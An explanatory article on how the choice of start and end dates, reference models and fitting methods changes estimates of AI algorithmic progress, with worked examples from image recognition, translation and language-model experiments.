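# How the choice of start and end dates changes estimates of AI algorithmic progress

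## What the estimates measure and where the dates come in

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. It comes from new model designs and training methods, and also from better training data, which is why some writers call it software progress instead. Since 2020, researchers have published estimates of its yearly rate with central values from below 2x to about 20x. Many of these estimates use only a few years of data, so the choice of start and end years can change the result considerably.

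### A curve that shifts

Estimates of algorithmic progress start from the observation that models usually perform better when they are trained with more compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used in training. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and a performance score on the vertical axis, models that share the same algorithms and data form a rising line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes algorithmic progress as a shift of this line to the left. After an improvement, developers need less compute to reach the same performance, and the width of the shift is the efficiency gain.

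Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took the idea of holding performance fixed from older parts of computer science. They did so because scores on AI tests come in different units and are hard to compare even within one unit. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99%, for example, is a much bigger achievement than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Holding performance fixed let them measure progress as a ratio of compute, which avoids these problems.

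Suppose an old method needs 8 units of compute to reach some score and a new method needs 2. The efficiency gain is 4. A developer who now spends 10 units on the new method gets a model about as good as 40 units would have bought with the old one, and those 40 units are the run's effective compute, that is, training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. The number means something only relative to the old method, the reference model. Hernandez and Brown did this sum for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain and got a factor of 7.5 million. (Their efficiency series ran on to 2019, when the gain stood at 44-fold, but the compute series stopped in 2018, so they used the earlier figure. Even here an end date slips in.)

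Real improvements may change the line's slope as well as shift it sideways. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In Epoch AI's summary of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with training compute. So the efficiency gain between two years may have a single value only at a specified scale.

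### Halving times, yearly factors and log points

Researchers report the speed of progress in several units. The halving time is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. (Many papers call the same quantity a doubling time, because effective compute doubles as the requirement halves.) The yearly factor is the efficiency gain over one year. Log points per year are the natural logarithm of that factor. For a halving time of h months:

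yearly factor = 2^(12/h)

log points per year = ln(2) × 12/h

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about 8 months for 2012 to 2023. A year contains 12/8 = 1.5 such periods, so the yearly factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8x, and its natural logarithm is 1.04.

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7x | 0.52 |
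| 8 months | 2.8x | 1.04 |
| 7.6 months | 3x | 1.10 |
| 6 months | 4x | 1.39 |
| 4 months | 8x | 2.08 |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 2.30 |

Log points are the easiest of these units to work with because they can be added together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5x a year, which is 1.61 log points. Adding 1.04 log points for algorithmic progress gives effective compute growth of 2.65 log points a year, or about 14x.

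Log points can also be averaged over time. If progress runs at one rate for two years and another for the next two, the rate over all four years is the simple average of the two rates in log points. This doesn't work with halving times. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) averages a halving time of about 8 months for training efficiency and one of about 4 months for the efficiency of running a model to get 6 months, or 4x a year. Averaging the two rates in log points gives 1.56 a year, which is 4.8x a year and a halving time of 5.3 months. The difference hardly matters for a rough compromise, but it matters more when someone divides a series into periods and compares them.

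### Three facts per model, and four dates

To estimate a rate of progress, a researcher needs to know how much compute went into training each model, how well it performs, and when it came out. Epoch AI points out that training compute is often not public, and that measuring performance requires a test that stays useful for a long time. Few tests do. By Hernandez and Brown's count, AI systems took 15 years to match humans at reading the handwritten digits of the MNIST test, 7 years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 9 months on GLUE, a test of language understanding. Missing data also shrinks the sample. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models but had complete enough records for only about 231. Their dataset nominally starts in 2012, but they calculate the total gain from 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they know.

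The sample window is the period between the data's start and end dates. Researchers choose it, but gaps in the record limit their choice, and windows tend to start or end near one of four events.

AlexNet, in 2012, was a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, and its success set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The transformer, in 2017, was a network design built around "attention", a mechanism that helps a model pick out the most important parts of its input. Large language models, from 2020 on, were transformers trained on huge quantities of text with far more compute than before, and OpenAI's GPT-3 made them famous. Reasoning models, from September 2024, are language models that write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs). OpenAI's o1 was the first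 reasoning model to reach the public.

Each event limits which systems a researcher can compare. Hernandez and Brown set their performance level at AlexNet's, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs. No earlier system had reached that level, so their series could not start before 2012. Data on language models is sparse before 2017. A series of training compute is harder to continue past September 2024, because developers publish little about the compute they use in the later stages of training, which produce models' reasoning ability.

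A window that starts at a landmark model leaves out the advance that model made. AlexNet was a large advance over earlier systems, but Hernandez and Brown used it as their reference model and so counted only the progress that followed. For this reason, they thought their 44-fold gain might strongly underestimate progress in image recognition. Starting a year earlier would include AlexNet's advance, but it would require an extrapolation, possibly a wild one, of how much compute the older systems would have needed to match AlexNet.

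### Same method, different windows

Two researchers can apply the same method to the same field and report different rates of progress because they chose different start and end dates. Hernandez and Brown's figures for machine translation are an example. Between Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, and the transformer of 2017, the compute needed for a fixed quality of translation fell 61-fold in three years, a halving time of 6 months. Between GNMT, Google's 2016 system, and the same transformer, it fell 9-fold in one year, a halving time of about 4 months. Both comparisons use the same family of tests and end with the same system, but moving the start from 2014 to 2016 raises the estimated rate from about 4x a year to 9x.

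Noise could account for the gap. Each of these rates rests on only two models, so a quirk in either one distorts the result. Short windows magnify the distortion because the gain has to be scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to an implausible 5¹² (about 240 million) a year.

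The rate itself may also have changed. The transformer was a big step, and the window from 2016 to 2017 contains little else, whereas the longer window spreads that step over three years. The implications for forecasting depend on what happened next. The transformer was a level shift (a one-off jump) if progress then returned to its old pace, and a slope change if the pace stayed higher. Data ending in 2017 can't show which it was. Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to expect jumps. They attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured (in logarithms, at 2023 levels of compute) to the single move from LSTMs to transformers, and describe progress as long stretches of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture.

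Another possibility is that the two windows measure different things. In each pair, the older system sets the translation quality that the newer one has to match, so a new start date also brings a new target. How much this matters is disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the choice between an easy and a hard target could change the estimated pace in image recognition by around a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time for both targets they tried, 16 and 17 months, but they tested only two targets.

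For language models, what the estimates measure has changed even more. Ho and colleagues count only pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. Later estimates include some of the stages that follow, but without a good record of the compute those stages used. Bengio and colleagues explain that reasoning models also get part of their advantage from extra compute at the time of use. A graph with training compute on its horizontal axis doesn't show that extra compute, so the better answers it produces can look like algorithmic progress.

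How to use the two estimates depends on why they differ. If the gap is noise, the longer window is probably the better guide, and both estimates need wider error bars. If the rate has changed, a forecaster should put more weight on the recent years, even though there are few of them. If the measure has changed, averaging the two numbers would be a mistake because they measure different things.

### Why a threshold raises the stakes

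Researchers also use the rate of algorithmic progress to estimate the returns to research, written r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative research input is all the staff time, spending or experiment compute that has gone into AI research so far. If doubling that total also doubles efficiency, r is 1; if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

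The value r = 1 matters in a scenario where AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips. More efficient software then lets the same chips do more research, while the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research then multiplies the pace of new research by 2^r, but the next doubling requires twice as much research. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. This time shrinks with each doubling if r is above 1, grows if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1. For example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before when r is 2, and about 1.4 times as long when r is 0.5.

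Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this threshold to judge whether automated research would accelerate. They add that r must fall below 1 eventually, as software runs into physical limits, and they call the assumption of proportional growth potentially questionable when efficiency refers to training. (For the efficiency of running models it is more natural: halve the cost of an automated researcher and the same chips run two.)

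Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research input, so a sample window that changes estimated efficiency growth also changes the estimate of r. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and even a small change can move an estimate from one side to the other. For example, with the growth of research input held the same, an estimate of 1.2 based on a halving time of 8 months falls to 0.96 if a different window gives a halving time of 10 months.

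## How a start or end date moves a fitted growth rate

The effect of a new start or end date on a halving time depends on how the researcher calculates one rate from a list of models and on what happened near the two ends of the list.

Counting efficiency in doublings keeps the arithmetic simple. A method that needs an eighth of the reference model's compute is three doublings ahead of it. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the number of doublings per year, so one doubling a year is a halving time of 12 months.

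### Two points or a fitted line

The simplest rate uses only the first and last observations:

two-point rate = (last value − first value) / years between them

Hernandez and Brown's figures for machine translation use only the first and last observations. The usual alternative is to fit a least-squares line, the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the observations. Its slope is the growth rate. The World Bank's *Methodologies*, a guide to its economic statistics, describes both methods. The Bank fits a line to the logarithms of the yearly values wherever a series is long enough, and uses an endpoint formula for some figures on population and the labour force. The Bank warns that the endpoint formula ignores the values in between, and that a fitted rate need not match the actual growth between any two years.

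A fitted line uses every observation, though not equally. The slope is a weighted sum of the values, and the weight on the observation from year t is:

weight = (t − mean t) / Σ(t − mean t)²

For seven yearly observations from 2020 to 2026, the deviations from the mean year, 2023, run from −3 to 3, and their squares add up to 28. In the fitted slope, the 2026 observation therefore has a weight of 3/28, the 2020 observation has −3/28, and the 2023 observation has zero. If the 2026 value is one doubling too high, the slope rises by 0.107 doublings a year. In a window from 2012 to 2026, the squares add up to 280, and the same error raises the slope by only 0.025. The error raises the two-point rate by more, 0.167 in the short window and 0.071 in the long one.

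With three evenly spaced observations, the middle one has zero weight in the fitted slope, so the fitted growth rate equals the rate between the first and last observations. Some AI estimates come close to this case. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, includes a check that fits trend lines to the best models at a given compute budget whenever there are at least three.

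A revision by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, shows the weights at work. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Two versions of GPT-4, from early in the data since 2023, fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, from the end, rose by 55% and 11%. With one end lower and the other higher, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The doubling time for the whole series since 2019 stayed at 196 days, with METR's old estimates for the three earliest models still in place. (METR also fitted the new trend to fewer models, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

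### An invented series that speeds up

Suppose efficiency doubles once a year from 2012 to 2023 and twice a year from 2023 to 2026, with one noise-free observation each year. Efficiency is then 11 doublings above its 2012 level in 2023 and 17 above it in 2026.

Windows that end in 2023 all give 1.00 doubling a year, regardless of start date. For windows that end in 2026, the fitted rate depends on the start date. A line fitted from 2012 gives 1.14 doublings a year, a halving time of 10.6 months. A line from 2017 gives 1.28, or 9.4 months, and a line from 2020 gives 1.50, or 8.0 months.

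Efficiency is 1, 2 and 3 doublings ahead of the old pace in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In the window from 2020, those years have weights of 1/28, 2/28 and 3/28 in the fitted slope, so the slope rises by (1 + 4 + 9)/28, or 0.50. In the longer windows, the same three years are a smaller part of the data, so they raise the slope less.

None of the three slopes equals 2, the rate at which efficiency is growing in 2026. Extending the line from 2012 at its own slope of 1.14 would give about an 11-fold gain over the next three years, while the current rate would give 64-fold. But 1.14 is still a good summary of 2012 to 2026, and two windows can give different rates without either being miscalculated. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) makes a similar point about climate data. It fits simple trend models to temperature records from five start years between 1950 and 1990, and treats each new start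 year as a change in what the model summarises. One of its models, a curve with constant acceleration, gives nearly the same present level of warming from every start year, but the acceleration varies.

Testing different start dates can make an estimate look more reliable than it is. In the example, a researcher working in 2023 could try every start year, get 1.00 each time and reasonably call the result robust. The estimate would be correct for the years up to 2023, but by 2026 the true rate would be twice as high.

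In METR's time horizons, as in the windows that end in 2026, a later start date gives a faster fitted growth rate. The doubling time is 196 days when the fit starts in 2019, 131 days when it starts in 2023 and 89 days when it starts in 2024. Either a lasting acceleration or a one-time jump would produce this pattern.

### A jump that looks like an acceleration

In a second version of the invented series, efficiency doubles once a year throughout, except that a single advance in 2024 adds three more doublings at once. Like the first version, it stands at 11 doublings in 2023 and 17 in 2026, but it has a level shift where the first has a slope change.

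| Window to 2026 from | Slope if the rate doubles after 2023 | Slope if there is one jump in 2024 | Two-point rate, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.14 (10.6 months) | 1.19 (10.1 months) | 1.21 (9.9 months) |
| 2017 | 1.28 (9.4 months) | 1.38 (8.7 months) | 1.33 (9.0 months) |
| 2020 | 1.50 (8.0 months) | 1.64 (7.3 months) | 1.50 (8.0 months) |

The jump gives the steeper line in every window, although the yearly rate outside the jump never changed. This is because all of the jump's gains come in 2024, so the 2024 and 2025 observations are higher than under the faster rate, and both have positive weights. The two-point rate is the same in both cases because they share the same endpoints.

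The two series diverge soon afterwards. By 2029 the series with the faster rate would reach 23 doublings and the series with the jump would reach 20, an eightfold difference in efficiency. The series with the jump would be behind despite having the steeper fitted slope.

Researchers who study the effects of policies and other events on a series have a standard model for this problem. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* writes it with separate terms for the two kinds of change:

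y(t) = b0 + b1 × t + b2 × D + b3 × (t − T) × D

Here T is the date of the interruption, and D is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b2 is the change in level, and b3 is the change in slope. In the invented series with the jump, T is 2024, b2 is 3 and b3 is 0. In the series with the faster rate, T is 2023, b2 is 0 and b3 is 1.

Analysts sometimes leave out one of the two terms. According to *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis*, that choice depends on what they already assume about how the event affects the outcome. A wrong assumption can make a jump look like a change of slope, or the reverse. If a model fitted from 2012 to the series with the jump allows only a change of slope in 2023, the rate appears to go from 1.04 to 2.14 doublings a year. If a model fitted to the series with the faster rate allows only a jump in 2024, the result is a jump of 1.9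 doublings and a nearly constant rate of 1.01 doublings a year.

A researcher could instead fit a line to the last few years alone. In the series with the jump, a line from 2023 to 2026 has a slope of 1.9, but a line from 2024 to 2026 has a slope of 1.0 because it leaves out the jump.

Climate researchers argued over a similar choice when they tested for a "pause" in global warming. Many fitted a separate line to the supposed pause, which let the trend jump at the start of the interval. Risbey (2018) calls this practice common but questionable, repeats the tests with trends that must join up with the neighbouring data, and finds little or no statistical evidence for a pause. The objection to letting the trend jump is weaker for AI, since a new architecture may really produce a jump. The rare changes of architecture that Gundlach and colleagues describe would give a series much like the second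 series. But allowing for a jump leaves very few observations for estimating the new rate.

### What a short window costs

Real observations scatter around any trend. Suppose that each one has an independent error of typical size s, measured in doublings. The standard error of the slope, meaning the typical size of the error that this noise leaves in it, is then:

standard error = s / √Σ(t − mean t)²

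A shorter window makes the fitted slope less certain. If s is the typical error in each yearly efficiency figure, measured in doublings, the slope's standard error for windows ending in 2026 is 0.060s with a 2012 start, 0.110s with a 2017 start and 0.189s with a 2020 start. Halving the number of yearly observations multiplies the standard error of a slope by about 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for a simple average, because it also removes the years furthest from the middle of the window, which constrain the slope most. When s is 1, so that efficiency figures are typically off by a factor of two, the 95% interval for the halving time in the first invented series is 9.6 to 11.8 months with the 2012 start and 6.4 to 10.6 months with the 2020 start.

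The narrower interval could mislead a forecaster, because it is centred on an out-of-date rate and excludes the current halving time of 6 months by a wide margin. A window from 2023 would be centred on the current rate, but with four observations its standard error is 0.447s. Counting both bias and standard error, it estimates the current rate better than the window from 2020 if s is below about 1.2 doublings. Above that, the window from 2020 is more accurate. This comparison assumes that the researcher knows the rate changed in 2023. If the rate never changed, the longest window is best, and shortening it only adds noise.

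The choice of window partly depends on how often rates of progress change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes on the costs of 53 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy. They estimated a rate from the changes leading up to past dates, then checked the forecast against what followed. The errors fell as the window grew. Some of the series had clear breaks in trend, but these weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

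That is decent evidence for using a long window by default. It's weaker evidence for doing so when a series contains a known abrupt change, and the 53 technologies did not include AI algorithms. Farmer and Lafond say that a shorter window can be better when the underlying rate changes.

They also doubt that the noise is independent, and prefer a model in which each year's shock stays in the series and later shocks add to it. An error in one AI model's reported compute doesn't carry over to the next, but a better training method stays in use, so AI series probably contain both kinds of noise. If all shocks last, the intermediate observations add nothing to the estimate of the rate, and the two-point formula is correct. The standard error is then the size of a yearly shock divided by the square root of the number of years. Shortening the period from 14 years to 6 makes the rate about 1.5 times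 as uncertain, compared with 3.2 times for a fitted line under independent noise.

A short window does less harm in that case, though forecasts remain poor with any window. For a forecast five years ahead, 14 years of data instead of 6 reduces the typical error by only about 14%, because most of the error comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. Even these figures are optimistic, because Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tended to continue in the same direction from one year to the next, and a model without that tendency understated the mean squared forecast error by about a factor of two.

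Growth rate estimates for AI often rest on so few models that removing one can change the result. *Think Fast* (2026) measures time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and finds a doubling time of 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691. Excluding GPT-3.5 raises the estimate to 427 days, and excluding GPT-4 lowers it to 327. *Think Fast* calls the result robust because the wide intervals overlap. That is fair, but intervals this wide are also compatible with many quite different rates.

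The choice of start date can change a result even when there are hundreds of observations. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) tests five temperature datasets for acceleration, with more than 500 observations in each. All five show acceleration at the 5% significance level when the data start in 1955 or 1960, but only three do when the data start in 1970, one in 1975 and three in 1980. A trend fitted to a dozen or so AI models is unlikely to be less sensitive to the start date.

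### Ending on a record

Researchers tracking the frontier often keep only the models that set a record at release. METR counts 11 of the 14 models on its revised list as state of the art. It left out some older models because they were far from the frontier at release and unlikely to change the trend.

A series of records ends on a record by construction, so a quiet spell after the last one leaves no trace. Suppose that progress in the first invented series stops dead after 2026. In 2028 the list of records still ends in 2026, and the line from 2020 still has a slope of 1.50. Adding observations for 2027 and 2028 at the unchanged level would lower it to 1.30. (The two-point rate has the same weakness if the researcher divides by the time up to the last record instead of the time up to the present.)

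The fitted growth rate also depends on whether the data end just before or just after a release. Suppose a series includes only record-setting models and grows by one doubling a year, but the 2026 model comes out one doubling above the trend. A line fitted from 2020 to 2025 has a slope of 1.00 doublings a year, and including the 2026 model raises it to 1.11. The 2027 model, back on trend, would lower the slope, but it only equals the 2026 model, so it sets no record and is left out. The slope doesn't fall until the 2028 model is added.

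Some of a record's lead may be luck. If five models are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score among them will be too high by 1.16s on average. This doesn't change the slope if every year's observation is the best of five, but if only the 2026 observation is, the slope from 2020 rises by about 0.12s. A lucky score at the start of a series has the opposite effect. For each band of capability, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts one of its calculations from the first model to reach that band. If a lucky score put that model in the band, its compute is too low for its apparent capability, and the later savings look smaller than they were.

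The newest record is often the hardest to measure, because few test tasks are difficult enough for it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper limit is 2.3 times the central estimate, or 1.2 doublings above it. This observation was at the end of the trend, where a data point has the most effect on the fitted growth rate.

A run of records is weak evidence of acceleration, since a steadily rising series also breaks records often. Global temperature set new records in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the first time that three had come in a row. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017) found in *Global temperature evolution* that the streak was not in itself statistical evidence of faster warming, and that the data fitted a steady trend since the 1970s. For an AI series, a researcher can at least report the slope with and without the latest record,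 and include models that didn't set records in the fit. Trying many more dates, as rolling windows do, shows more fully how the slope varies with the dates, but also gives more chances to find an acceleration by accident.

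## Experiments that re-run old and new models

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new models on the same task and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Researchers who do this rely less on the scores and compute figures that developers chose to publish. They must still choose an old model, a new model and a level of performance, and all three choices affect the sample window.

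### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown used this design for image recognition. They took open-source versions of more than a dozen models, kept nearly all the suggested training settings, and trained each model until it was as accurate as AlexNet. For each one they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it. AlexNet needed 90 passes. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 4 passes with about half as many operations in each, which accounts for the 44-fold gain and the halving time of about 16 months. (EfficientNet's developers supplied its figures, so the last point in the series isn't really a re-run.)

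The models in between make it possible to cut the same series at other dates. GoogLeNet (2014) was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, the first ShuffleNet (2017) 21 times and the second (2018) 25 times. Spreading each gain over whole calendar years gives these two-point rates:

| Window | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | 21x | 14 months |
| 2012–2018 | 25x | 16 months |
| 2012–2019 | 44x | 15 months |
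| 2014–2019 | 10x | 18 months |
| 2017–2019 | 2.1x | 22 months |

The windows of five years or more give fairly similar estimates. The last row is weak evidence of a slowdown because it is based on two models and on dates rounded to the year.

Details of the training runs matter about as much as the dates. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy by the 62nd of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its creators had stopped there, the efficiency gain would have been 30x instead of 44x, which lengthens the two-point halving time from 15 months to 17. They also smoothed the learning-rate schedule (which sets how much a model's weights change at each stage of training) for every model they trained except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times, which equals 16 to 32 months of progress at a halving time of 16 months.

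### Translation over three years

The 61-fold gain in translation between 2014 and 2017 equals 3.9-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold a year for image recognition. On a natural-log scale, the translation rate is 2.5 times as fast (1.37 a year against 0.54). Three years at the image-recognition rate would have produced a 5-fold gain.

Between 2014 and 2017, the image series gained just under 5x, so translation improved about 2.5 times as fast even over the same years, and the shorter window doesn't explain the gap. A better explanation is that the translation window ends with the transformer, while image recognition had no comparable leap in that period. Translation may also have been easier to improve at the time, and two models aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

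The translation figure is also a calculation from reported numbers. Hernandez and Brown started from an estimate of 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 2014 system. The transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, and its developers told them that it had caught up with the older system about 20% of the way through training:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61

If it had caught up at 30%, the gain would be 40x and the halving time would be nearly 7 months instead of 6, so the rate doesn't depend much on this guess.

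Hernandez and Brown's shortest window is much less useful. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota and matched the original's skill two months later with a fifth of the compute, a halving time of 25 days. The original system needed part of its compute because the game itself changed about every two weeks during ten months of training. Hernandez and Brown didn't treat this rate as comparable with the others, since it came largely from one research group.

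### A harder target starts the clock later

A series that uses AlexNet's accuracy as its target starts in 2012, while one that used the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger model, would start in 2015. A researcher who raises the target therefore also moves the start date, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice of dates.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how the halving time depends on the target accuracy, meaning the share of photographs a model labels correctly on its first guess. AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%. The yearly factors follow from the halving times.

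| Target accuracy | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.1x |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000x |

Most of the tenfold spread in halving times comes from the last row. The halving time falls by less than a third between 60% and 84%, then by a factor of eight between 84% and 88%.

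Their formula, fitted to published results, helps explain the collapse. It treats accuracy as the product of a compute term and a data term, neither of which can exceed 1. With 2012 methods and AlexNet's 1.28 million training images, their coefficients put the data term at about 0.86. Even with unlimited compute, accuracy could then reach about 86% but not 88%. Old methods need an enormous amount of compute to get close to such a ceiling, so a small improvement that raises it appears to save much of that compute.

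In 2021 the best models without extra training data reached about 87%. A series with an 88% target would have had almost no history when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in 2022, and a rate of 250,000x a year isn't believable for any research field. But the milder trend in the other rows is believable, and it means that series with later start dates tend to show faster measured progress. Hernandez and Brown's similar halving times for two targets are weak evidence against this, because both targets were well behind the best models by 2019.

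An old, easy target causes a different problem at the end of the series, because only AlexNet's designers had tuned their model for that level of accuracy. VGG-11 is more accurate when fully trained, but it needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown found that shrinking ResNet-50 to a more suitable size made it 2.1 times as efficient at the same task. As the end date gets further from the target's year, the comparison probably leaves out more of newer models' strengths.

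### Removing improvements from a language model

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose first version appeared in November 2025, applies the re-run design to language models and covers 2012 to 2023. It measures performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that put an older component back into a modern model to see how much worse it gets. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function, the formula applied inside each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range,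 from after each block to before it reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Newer learning-rate schedules reduced it by a factor of less than 1.05. Papers that proposed an improvement usually reported larger gains than later papers that tested it alongside others.

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicts a combined gain of about 3.5x, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four together, the difference was only 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the original Model T. Spread over 2017 to 2023, 3.5x is 23% a year and 1.33x is 5% a year, so anyone who adds up a list of recent inventions could overstate the recent rate considerably. (The 1.33x comes from lines fitted across several model sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7x, so this number isn't very firm either.)

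The revised version of the paper raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at this scale from about 6x to about 8x. The first version's total was 60x, which included rough values from other research for improvements in datasets, ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Ho and colleagues had inferred 22,000x from published models.

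### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing progress appeared when the experimenters varied the compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million, and put equal effort into tuning the learning rates of each. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute C:

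loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. The modern transformer and a version with the four older components had almost the same α, so the gain between them stays about constant. The LSTM's α was smaller. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C gives:

gain = k × C^(α_transformer/α_LSTM − 1)

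Here k is a constant. The transformer's α is larger, so the gain grows with scale. If the two values of α were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

The other scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Kaplan gave influential advice to put most of any extra compute into larger models and less into more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives mathematically that this correction reduces the compute needed by less than 10x for most of the range between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

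At the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the first version attributed a 725x gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7x to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6x to everything else. These multiply to about 6,930x, or 2.2x a year since 2012. The current version reduces the transformer gain to 352x and the total to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a log scale, transformers and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the revised total.

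### One series, two reference models

Suppose a developer never changes its transformer recipe, which uses a mixture-of-experts design, but trains it each year with 4.2 times as much compute as the year before. That is roughly the historical growth rate for leading models. The model's loss falls each year.

When each year's transformer is compared with an LSTM, the LSTM needs a larger multiple of the transformer's compute every year to match its loss, because the LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this multiple grows by about 63% a year, or 11.5-fold over five years. A researcher using the LSTM as the reference model would report a halving time of 17 months.

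An ordinary transformer without the mixture-of-experts design needs about twice as much compute as the same models in the first, second and fifth years. Measured against this transformer, growth is zero, which is correct because the developer has invented nothing since the first year. The 63% would be a real advantage over someone who kept scaling up LSTMs, but no leading developer is doing that.

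MIT FutureTech, the research lab that ran the experiments, concludes that what looks like algorithmic progress may come from growing compute instead of many small inventions. If so, forecasting algorithmic progress also requires forecasting compute. The transformer's lead grows 63% a year when compute grows 4.2-fold a year, so it scales roughly as C^0.34, where C is compute. If compute only doubled each year, the lead would grow 27% a year, with no change in the quality of research.

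### Starting before or after 2017

For a sample window, the important question is whether the reference model is older than the transformer. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 91x for the compute of leading models in 2017. Combining this with its figures for 2023 gives the following rates:

| Window | Reference model | Gain | Yearly factor | Halving time |
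|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | LSTM | 91x | 2.5x | 9 months |
| 2012–2023 | LSTM | 6,930x | 2.2x | 10 months |
| 2017–2023 | LSTM | 76x | 2.1x | 12 months |
| 2017–2023 | Early transformer | 9.6x | 1.5x | 22 months |

The last two rows cover the same years and the same inventions, but changing the reference model nearly doubles the halving time. The 76x is the product of 9.6x (3.7 × 2.6) from new methods after 2017 and 8x from the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as developers bought more compute.

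A series that starts in 2012 normally uses an older architecture as the reference, and one that starts in 2018 normally uses a transformer. The start date therefore determines both whether the window includes the 2017 jump and whether later growth in compute adds to the measured gain. The statistical models of level shifts and slope changes don't handle this well. The transformer produces both a jump and a steeper slope afterwards when measured against an LSTM, but a series that starts just after the transformer was introduced contains neither.

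The experiments cover little of the progress made before 2017. They used a generic LSTM that would have been available in 2012, and did not measure any gains between that design and the transformer. An estimate for 2012 to 2016 based on these results would therefore show no progress, which surely understates what happened in those years.

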